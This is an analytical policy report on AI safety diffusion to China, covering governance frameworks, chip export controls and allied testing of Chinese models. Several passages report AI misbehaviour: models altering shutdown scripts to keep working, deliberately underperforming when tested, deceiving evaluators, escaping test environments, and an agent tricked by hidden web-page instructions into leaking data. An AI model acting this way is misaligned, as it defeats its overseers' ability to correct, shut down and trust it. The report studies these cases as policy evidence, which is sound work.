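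The software is a clearer case of borrowing than a shared test, because two teams can easily think of the same test independently. The laboratory ran some of its tests with Inspect, a program that the British institute released as open source in May 2024. An evaluator gives Inspect a set of tasks and specifies how the model may attempt them and how to mark the results. Inspect then runs the tests and keeps a log of what the model did.

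Inspect also gives outsiders a little of what members get from joint exercises. They can read the code that handles settings like those that caused the mismatched Llama 3.1 scores, and run it unchanged. They still have no colleague at the British institute to explain an odd result, and no access to any test data it keeps private.

These methods could spread from the laboratory into Chinese standards. On 20 March 2026 TC260, the national standards committee, set up a working group on AI safety with Zhou as its chair. At the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Four vice-chairs come from other security and testing bodies, including a research institute of the police ministry.

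The priorities TC260 published in April were closer to everyday regulation. They included agent safety, safeguards, data protection and chatbots that imitate people, but did not list deception or help with weapons separately. CAICT had already added frontier risks such as self-awareness and deception to its benchmark in February, but the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of them.

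### Loss of control in government guidance

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the direction of the internet regulator. The three versions show how official thinking about loss of control has changed.

| Version | Date | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | An extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control |
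| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Self-awareness remains on the list of risks; technical measures include kill switches |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Preventing loss of control is part of one of five governing principles; models that resist shutdown or deceive testers count as a present risk |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credited the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". That version came out two months before the institute network first met, so the network cannot have inspired it, although the British and American institutes or the Bletchley summit might have. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The second has more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life,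 including a way to return a model to an earlier version during development.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), made a bigger change. Its section on faults within models describes systems that take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. A separate box gives examples of models that had changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, recognised a test and deliberately done worse, or broken out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores. TC260 warned that such behaviour also makes safety tests less reliable.

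This is much more useful to a tester than a warning about self-awareness, because testers can check whether a model has edited a shutdown script, but nobody knows how to measure whether it is self-aware.

TC260 attributes the examples to unnamed "industry reports", but they closely resemble published foreign cases. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had altered a shutdown script in an experiment. OpenAI's agents also attacked outside systems in the months before the new framework appeared. Chinese officials therefore probably learned about these dangers from what foreign developers and researchers had published, which they could read without being members of the network.

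The political language around the examples comes from Chinese sources. The framework's opening sentence repeats a passage word for word from Xi's speech at the World AI Conference two months earlier. The principle on loss of control calls for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, much like China's latest Five-Year Plan. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) traces the plan's version to Xi's remarks to the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, in April 2025.

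Wording may also have passed from technical committees to Chinese leaders. Xi's speech distinguished "inherent and secondary risks", which DigiChina read as a possible sign that he was worried about safety flaws in the design of models. TC260 had sorted risks into inherent, application and derivative ones in 2025. Anyone who looked only for phrases such as "human control" could easily mistake this exchange between Chinese leaders and technical committees for convergence with the allies.

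Chinese organisations also drafted the framework. Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, lists the drafters as a cyberspace research academy and a technical centre of the internet regulator, along with research institutes and companies it does not name. The framework names WAICO as a place for international cooperation. It also lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk, and it puts them under the same heading, *anquan* (safety or security), as models that deceive their testers.

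### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

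According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Qing Yuan did not call for slower development.

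If "explosion" is the right translation, the idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1965, arguing that a sufficiently clever machine could design still cleverer ones. Chinese developers are more enthusiastic about the idea than the party's journal. Zhipu promised in Seoul to halt models it could not make safe, but it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, which is close to what the journal warned about.

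Qing Yuan blamed "club-style" small circles and repeated rounds of export controls for destroying trust and making joint risk assessment harder. The complaint serves Beijing's interests, so it is weak evidence that exclusion has harmed safety. It appeared alongside a call for firmer red lines, and Qing Yuan did not use the restrictions as a reason to relax safety rules at home, which would have been a sign of a security dilemma.

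The proposed cooperation is modest compared with the warning. *Qiushi*'s *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a later extract from the essay, suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. It also recommends that countries not impose a single model of regulation on others. Joint tests for loss of control would presumably come much later.

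### Who carries the ideas

Many safety rules and methods can reach China without personal contact, since anyone there can read the Seoul commitments or download Inspect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which is public on the website of Singapore's safety institute, has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the research for governments, and China nominated an expert to advise on its first edition. That report could be among TC260's "industry reports", but nobody outside the committee can tell without a citation.

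Ideas from scientists' meetings are easier to trace. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading researchers from China and the West since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI that included self-replication, deception, cyberattacks and help with weapons. All four subjects appeared in the Shanghai framework 16 months later.

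The group met in Shanghai in July 2025, just before the framework came out. In its statement, the Shanghai Consensus, it called on developers to give safety assurances and on governments to agree on verifiable behavioural red lines. It also warned that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control, a danger that earlier statements had mostly treated as a future one. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

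"Diffusion to China" is a slightly misleading description, because Chinese scientists helped write these statements and the ideas were partly theirs. The dialogues also gave foreign scientists access to officials. On the same trip, Hinton met a vice minister of science and Shanghai's party secretary, a member of the Politburo. The official accounts do not record which risks they discussed.

Chinese scientists can warn the country's leaders about AI without going through a foreign institute. Zheng Nanning, for example, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and in July he warned that self-improving AI could go beyond human "forecasts and control". TC260 used almost the same words in the preface to its third framework, though both may have been repeating a common phrase.

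Concordia AI connects many of these people. It helped write the Shanghai framework, its chief executive signed the Shanghai Consensus, and it has run workshops on AI emergencies with Tsinghua University, Oxford researchers and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It also reports on whether these efforts are working and has an interest in finding that they are. However, it has regularly pointed out gaps between announcements and practice in its newsletter.

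### Borrowed or home-grown?

Similarity between Chinese and allied safety practices is weak evidence of borrowing when developers on both sides build similar models with similar faults. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda "largely" because of the development of the technology, and then because groups within China had raised the issue. Neither cause requires allied cooperation, though the groups could have picked up some of their arguments abroad.

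Incidents in China also prompted safety warnings and guidance. In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly among Chinese users. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", in which "lobster" refers to the software. The manual's title drew more than a million views on one social network. TC260 also drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent.

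OpenClaw explains the third framework's attention to agents well, but it explains other changes less well. CAICT released its benchmark with tests for deception and loss of control on 10 February, five days after the first warning, so it must have begun work on it before the warning. Thirteen Chinese companies had also signed commitments on agent safety by early February. Security warnings about leaked data would not by themselves lead anyone to test whether a model hides its abilities, so foreign research better explains those tests.

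The party's wish for control is harder to separate from safety. A government that wants chatbots to follow the official line has its own reasons to demand obedient AI, and strong safeguards serve both control and safety. TC260's section on attacks against models describes the danger as output of "illegal information", which in China can mean political criticism as well as instructions for a crime. But censorship does not require checking whether a model will sabotage its own shutdown, so the wish for control only partly explains Chinese texts that get that specific.

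### From wording to rules

None of the three frameworks is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told Chinese state television that the third was a benchmark which regulators "may follow" when managing the risks of AI products, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Companies that expect regulators to do so may well comply in advance. But an official at the internet regulator's technical centre admitted that regular tests were still lacking for safeguards, contaminated training data and hidden flaws in open-source components, according to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

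More authoritative Chinese documents have so far been vaguer and have tended to contain less about loss of control. The Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, calls for managing risk throughout an AI system's life, but the only risks it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* pointed out that an earlier revision of a Chinese law mentioned AI without creating new duties for developers.

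Two developments could change this. Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed an AI law that would ask developers to watch for and prevent catastrophes from loss of control, though the government has not said whether it will pass such a law. The Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on liability. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that providers of AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault, and that the court expects more care from developers of more autonomous systems.

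A judge deciding whether a developer took enough care would need a standard, and TC260's framework is an obvious candidate. If courts used it, its advice, which is based partly on foreign research, could gain legal weight without a new statute. No court is known to have done so yet.

### Would allied secrecy close these channels?

Secrecy would affect some channels much more than others. The British institute could stop publishing new versions of Inspect, but Chinese laboratories would keep the copies they had and could develop them further. Declarations and commitments have to be public to be effective. However, allied institutes already have reasons to withhold test data on biological or cyber threats. Without that data, Shanghai AI Laboratory can copy the categories of an allied test but has to write its own questions, and it may not discover that they are too easy.

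China would probably miss incident reports most. TC260's examples of models escaping tests or resisting shutdown depend on companies and researchers having made such behaviour public. If allied developers reported these cases only to their own governments, Chinese regulators would have to wait until somebody noticed Chinese models misbehaving in the same way. Qing Yuan described a related problem from 2026, when differing disclosure rules delayed the response to security flaws in open-source models that had hurt companies in dozens of countries.

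Access to the models themselves is already narrowing. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The decision also kept most outside researchers from studying the model. TC260 counts such opacity as a risk in itself because outsiders cannot easily audit the safeguards of closed models.

The scientists' dialogues could continue despite considerable official secrecy, because the participants mostly discuss published research. They are more vulnerable to legal uncertainty. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the US Entity List, which does not forbid non-commercial contact with it, but it is unclear what contact is allowed on a technical subject like AI. AI Frontiers expected the listing to have a "chilling effect", and researchers who are unsure whether a workshop is legal may not attend.

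## Do chip export controls weaken safety work in China?

American export controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power and have probably delayed their models by some months, but nobody has shown that the controls reduce safety testing in China. There is fairly good data on chips, little on release dates and almost none on safety spending, so claims about safety practice rest on interviews, a few cases and some calculations. Those calculations suggest that safety tests need too little computing power for a chip shortage to explain why a company skips them.

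### Four years of controls

The United States imposed its first chip export controls of this kind in October 2022, a year before the British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes. The controls covered chipmaking equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, calls them unilateral. They did not result from allied safety cooperation, though several states now take part in both.

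The controls have since grown "in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest rule.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of top training chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide tiers of chip licences and controls some model weights (trained parameters) |
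| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries |

China's chip shortage results from Beijing's policies as well as Washington's. After the H200 decision, Chinese companies waited several months before they could order the chip, and they could then order it only for specific institutions and applications, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2026 the United States approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled because Beijing had not cleared them, Forkast reported. The Chinese government wants its AI companies to have good chips, but it also wants them to buy from Chinese chipmakers.

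Chinese companies could also rent time on advanced chips in data centres outside China. The United States tried to stop this with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, as would a smaller number of the newer Blackwell chips. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of chips.

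A safety evaluator needs far fewer chips, so a small Chinese laboratory could in principle still rent enough to test models. But the limit seems to apply to a data centre's Chinese customers combined, and an operator may find it simpler to turn them all away. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so the rule's effects have barely begun. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) justified the rule on national security grounds and did not mention AI safety.

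### What the allies contribute

The United States could not enforce these controls alone. American companies design most of the best AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines largely from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own licence requirements for some chipmaking equipment in 2023.

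*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, urges the United States to work with both countries to keep high-end equipment out of China. This equipment may well be the hardest part for China to replace. In July 2026, Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that China was roughly five years from having its own usable EUV machine. They thought Washington was more likely to grant access to TSMC than to EUV tools.

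Some partners of the United States are also subject to its chip controls. The AI Diffusion Rule drew protests from American allies. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because the chips could end up in China, with an exception for American-owned customers. Singapore faces this requirement even though it belongs to the institute network and the United States shares testing methods with it. Taiwan makes the chips but is not a member of the network. The states that cooperate on safety are therefore not the same as those that cooperate on chip controls, but the United States and Japan are in both groups, so a Chinese official may not find the difference very reassuring.

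### How much computing power China has lost

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. That was less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies owned, and the share had been falling. The estimate counts Huawei's chips but leaves out smuggled chips, which may be numerous, and rented ones. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories still trained frontier models largely on foreign Blackwell-class hardware, through partners abroad, so ownership understates the computing power they could use before the November rule.

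Domestic production does not come close to filling the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, an assumption it considers very aggressive. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate of 1% to 2% of American capacity for 2026. Both organizations want to keep the controls, which gives them a reason to play down Huawei. But people in Shanghai, who mostly want the controls gone, also described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100".

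Estimates of China's total computing power are still partly guesses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts each kind of chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak speeds. This makes different chips easy to add up, but it ignores their memory and the networks that connect them, which both matter a great deal in training.

The effect of export controls on release dates is harder to measure. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) reports that two journalists toured Chinese AI laboratories in May 2026, and nearly every researcher complained to them that their company lacked the chips to train and run models. Two months later, a joint American and British evaluation found the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier. The headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*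 (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its flagship model. Unnamed sources said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

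The evidence is one delayed model and one forecast, from people who have a reason to blame Washington. The only cause the source gave for Zhipu's existing delay was better protection of American models against copying. The chip shortage is well documented, but it is unclear how much of the six-month gap the controls caused. Money, experience and Beijing's own purchasing policy could each explain part of the gap.

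### Does the shortage crowd out testing?

Several people in the Chinese industry told Graylin that the controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to cut corners. They argued that if the United States genuinely prioritized safety, it would let China have more chips. The first claim is plausible as an account of how managers behave, since a company with too few chips to train its next model will be tempted to skip work that doesn't help finish it.

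Testing a model takes little computing power compared with training it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Running the trained model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The number of parameters cancels out, so the fraction of the training computation that a test needs is the number of test tokens divided by three times the number of training tokens.

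Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. It then gives the model 5,000 dangerous tasks, with ten attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt. (These numbers are invented.)

| Testing programme | Test tokens | Cost relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| One full round | 1 billion | 0.002% |
| 100 rounds over the model's development | 100 billion | 0.2% |
| The same 100 rounds, if chips are ten times less efficient at running the model than at training it | 100 billion | 2% |

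Tests of AI agents can use millions of tokens on a single task, which would raise these figures, though few test suites contain thousands of tasks that long. Developers of open-weight models also don't have to supply all the chips for testing, because anyone with enough hardware can test these models, as Concordia AI and CAICT have both done.

A chip shortage could do more harm to safety work that continues after a model's release. Filters that check every conversation need computing power for as long as the service runs. Huawei has tried to make up for weak chips by linking as many as 8,192 of them into one system, but Graylin thinks this helps much more with training than with the cost of each answer. A company short of chips would save more by weakening its filters than by cancelling its tests. Some research also needs a lot of computing power. For example, a laboratory has to train at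 least two models to find out what happens when dangerous material is missing from the training data.

Skilled staff may be scarcer than chips. Chinese engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to domestic hardware, time they could have spent on safety. This seems a better argument that export controls weaken safety work than the one about how much computing power tests need, but nobody has published how many hours the adaptation takes or what the engineers would otherwise have done.

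The controls may also have encouraged open-weight releases. A company that can't run its model for millions of users can publish the parameters and let users supply the chips. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how open-weight models became central to Chinese AI soon after the first controls. Users can strip the safeguards from such models, so more open releases could weaken safety. However, Chinese laboratory leaders gave mainly commercial reasons for openness, and free models can help any latecomer win customers.

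If a shortage of chips were the main obstacle to safety work, companies with plenty of chips should devote a larger share of them to it. No developer is known to publish that share, but the limited evidence doesn't suggest that having plenty of chips is enough. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. It dissolved the team within a year, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that the team had never received the promised amount. xAI also has plenty of chips, yet Concordia AI found a sharp rise in the loss-of-control risk of its Grok models.

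Chinese companies also became more careful while chips were scarce. In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, and Zhipu reviewed GLM-5.3 before releasing its parameters in stages. The new American measures seem to have disrupted these two companies' schedules the most. Both might have done more safety work with better hardware, but the shortage did not stop them from accepting a less capable model or a slower release. They made these choices before the November rule added to the pressure on them. If Zhipu reviewed its next model, GLM-5.4, less carefully, that would be some evidence that the added pressure had affected its safety work.

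### Has the lead bought time for safety?

Supporters of the controls can argue that a leader who is well ahead can be more careful. Race models support this, provided that hostility doesn't grow along with the lead. Amodei's plan to slow down frontier development also relies on this argument. He wanted companies in democratic countries to use their lead for testing and to keep it through export controls. Without the controls, American developers might have had no lead to use for testing and even less reason to wait.

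In June 2026, the United States tried to use some of its lead over China for safety testing. According to FDD, an executive order on 2 June asked American companies to submit their models for a voluntary 30-day test of hacking ability before release. If the lead is six months, the test would use up about a sixth of it. But Anthropic then released Fable 5, reportedly a safer version of its Mythos model, without submitting it.

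On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said it would "abruptly disable" both models for everyone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

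The limits lasted less than three weeks and were not aimed specifically at China. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed them, and then restored global access to Fable. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Secretary said officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, so the limits probably hurt users in allied countries more than users in China.

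This episode gives only weak support to the argument that a lead gives developers time for safety work. Anthropic's lead was large enough that it could take its best models off the market for 18 days and still be months ahead of any Chinese rival. But the company did not choose this delay, and making a model serve American interests is not obviously the same as making it safe.

Other evidence is also discouraging. Anthropic had weakened its commitments to pause. The joint evaluation put the best Chinese open-weight model about six months behind, and two months later Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States could not pause because China wouldn't. If officials think that lead is too short for a pause, it's unclear how long a lead they would need.

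The American lead in AI gave Chinese regulators time to prepare for new dangers, a benefit that supporters of the lead rarely mention. The leading developer usually meets such dangers first, but regulators in China could learn from them only because Americans published their failures. China's latest governance framework seems to draw on cases that foreign developers and researchers had published.

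### Do slower models mean later dangers?

Even if nobody uses the lead to test more carefully, the controls may reduce risk by delaying dangerous models in China. A delay is particularly useful when the model is open-weight. Suppose an American company learns that its closed model can find serious flaws in common software. If six months pass before anyone can download a model with the same ability, defenders can use that time to fix the flaws.

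The data for this claim are better than for the others, because computing power and model capabilities are both measurable. But the delay may be short. FDD reported that by July 2026 Zhipu had publicly deployed products with capabilities similar to those of Mythos. That may overstate Zhipu's progress, since the joint evaluation found that the best Chinese open-weight model was still six months behind. The evaluation compared models overall, though, so the gap in hacking could be smaller.

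Chinese developers have also found ways to build capable models with less computing power. GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November, has 750 billion parameters, and the company says that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If this is right, keeping a chip out of China limits Chinese developers less than it used to. And once a model is public, attackers outside China can run it on their own hardware, which controls on Chinese companies do not limit.

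Such a delay does not improve safety practice in China. The controls could reduce the danger from Chinese AI without making Chinese developers more careful, and could even make them less careful. Supporters and critics often fail to address each other's arguments because supporters are mostly discussing the danger, while critics are mostly discussing how careful developers are.

*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay defending chip controls, concedes that limits on Chinese frontier models might be unnecessary because models at the time seemed well below the threshold for "dangerous". Several models have since crossed Concordia AI's key risk threshold, so that concession now looks out of date and the essay's case for delay is stronger.

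### Copying American models

Chinese laboratories can partly make up for having too few chips through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Distillation is an old and accepted technique when a company uses it on its own models. American developers have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission and call this theft of intellectual property. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes American companies and the US government as clamping down on tactics Chinese developers had long relied on.

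The accusations come from competitors, but they have some support on the Chinese side. One of the sources cited in The Business Times said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly delayed Zhipu's GLM-5.5. The safeguards could hardly have delayed the model unless Zhipu had been counting on distillation. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

American officials have considered two responses. A bill in Congress would let AI companies share information about distillation without breaking antitrust law, so that they could work together to interrupt a campaign while it is under way. Bessent preferred a threat, saying that additions to the Entity List "will be on the table". A coalition of 76 technology companies then published an open letter in support of open-weight models. Uren points out that many American businesses use those models, and that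 the best ones come from the Chinese laboratories accused of distillation.

It is unclear whether a crackdown on distillation would make Chinese models safer. Distillation probably transfers abilities more easily than safeguards, because a developer who collects millions of answers can keep the useful ones and discard the refusals. If so, stopping it would remove a cheap way to build capable models with weak safeguards. But American companies may also shut out Chinese evaluators when they block suspicious accounts. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, needed access to both Chinese and foreign models to compare them in its risk report.

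Threatening Chinese companies with the Entity List is unlikely to improve their safety practice, because testing their models doesn't keep them off the list. There is also little sign that being listed ends a company's safety work. The United States listed Zhipu in January 2025, and the company still held back GLM 5.3 for security reviews the following year. Listings do cause a great deal of resentment. According to Graylin and colleagues, removal from American lists was the request their Chinese contacts made most often. Huawei was an exception because it regards its listing as permanent.

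### China's own export controls

Within weeks of the American order against Anthropic, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting both closed and open-weight Chinese models and toughening penalties for distilling them, Reuters reported on 7 July 2026. The timing suggests that China was imitating the United States, but Mythos had also shown how much AI could help hackers, which would have worried Chinese officials whatever the United States did.

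On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft joint announcement with the science ministry, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with permission. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final version takes effect, exporters have to register before they sell a listed technology abroad or license it for foreign use.

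China's draft export rules would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to Xinhua. They would also restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it leaves the country.

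| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |
| Publishes the parameters for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The proposed controls would hardly limit open-weight release, because models that are already public are exempt and the ministry described the automatic licence as close to immediate. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration for open releases by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). GLM-5.3's weights also became public while the controls were still in draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3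 Weights Go Public* (2026).

The draft would make it easier to publish a model to the whole world than to install it for one foreign bank. This is strange for a safety policy, because a company that sells access can watch for abuse and correct its mistakes, but it can never recall parameters it has published. A desire to control valuable technology explains this ordering better than fear of misuse does.

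The ban on malicious-code technology is different, because its purpose is to prevent serious harm. The ministry gave misuse as one of its reasons for the controls and mentioned software that could attack critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ban could become important if officials applied it to general models good at writing malware, but the public summaries don't make clear whether they would.

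The two-trillion-parameter limit is also a poor measure of danger. GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, would be above it, while GLM-5.4 would be far below it, even though Zhipu claims that GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with two to three trillion. American chip controls encourage Chinese developers to build smaller, more efficient models, which China's own controls would miss.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), published in August, said that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control, and that Xi had called for both in the same speech. China's October draft leans towards openness, but even an automatic licence gives officials a filing for each release and a procedure that they could tighten later. In November, a month after China proposed its own export category for model weights, a US rule formally abolished the one that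 the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

### Do the controls make safety talks suspect?

Export controls could also damage safety work by making everything Americans call "safety" look like an excuse for holding China back. The writer Zilan Qian has argued that Americans should stop describing export controls as AI safety, because doing so makes it harder to promote AI safety in China. She described American researchers who assumed that a Chinese colleague would want to help with work on export controls.

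*Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies to her, agreeing that nobody should expect such help but arguing that the risk of a global catastrophe is lower when fewer actors hold powerful AI, regardless of who resents this. The essay compares the controls to efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, which did not prevent cooperation on reactor safety. Different organisations also handle chip controls and safety testing, so a Chinese company may trust a foreign testing group that has nothing to do with chips.

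Events partly support the reply, because the controls haven't yet made talks on AI safety impossible, though they may have made them suspect. While the controls were in force, Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, Shanghai AI Laboratory used the British institute's software, and Beijing agreed to its AI dialogue with Washington. When China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls in October 2026, its spokesperson said the country wanted to work with others on the risk of losing control of AI, according to Xinhua.

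Evidence also supports Qian's concern. Export controls and listings had replaced tariffs as the main grievance of the people Graylin met in Shanghai. They were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. Several nevertheless volunteered support for an international standard for safety tests modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin also thought that proposals about loss of control would get less attention than proposals to stop criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or weapons.

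US export controls have led China to impose controls of its own. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its controls to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China announced new export controls, some of which reached beyond its borders. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* reports that Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, presented China's measure as a response to the US extension. Soon afterwards the two governments suspended both measures for a year, which suggests that they were bargaining over trade. China is not known to have relaxed any AI safety rule in retaliation.

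*Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes a compromise in which the United States would stop selling chips to China but give Chinese companies broad access to them through the cloud, with some monitoring for dangerous work. Chinese developers would probably find this condescending, as the paper acknowledges. The November 2026 rule, however, restricts the cloud access that the compromise depends on. The rule may also leave the allies with less information. A cloud provider can check who its customers are and watch for signs of dangerous use, but no allied government can do that in a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips.

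## Do allied tests of Chinese models change how they are built and released?

Allied government institutes can download many of the leading Chinese models and test them without access to Chinese data centres. They have published several such tests since September 2025. Zhipu and Moonshot, two of the companies whose models they tested, took more care over hacking ability in their next releases. The timing is consistent with allied influence, but neither company is known to have cited an allied test. Chinese officials, American threats and the companies' own measurements could each explain the change.

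### Testing without permission

Institutes need a developer's consent only to test a model before its release. Once DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on rented chips and ask it anything. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it rented Nvidia chips in the cloud and used the settings DeepSeek recommended. To rule out errors in its set-up, it repeated a science test and got a score matching the one DeepSeek had published. It used Inspect, British software that Shanghai AI Laboratory also uses, to test the model as an agent.

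Tests of a downloaded model miss any safety work the developer does outside the model itself. DeepSeek may filter conversations on its own service, watch for abuse and close suspicious accounts, but those safeguards don't come with the download. Testers also cannot see which safety tests the company ran privately, or whether a bad result would have delayed the launch. The method does not work for closed models, such as Alibaba's most powerful one, because outsiders can only use them as customers do.

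Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the weights were due, so they must have tested a hosted version. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted.

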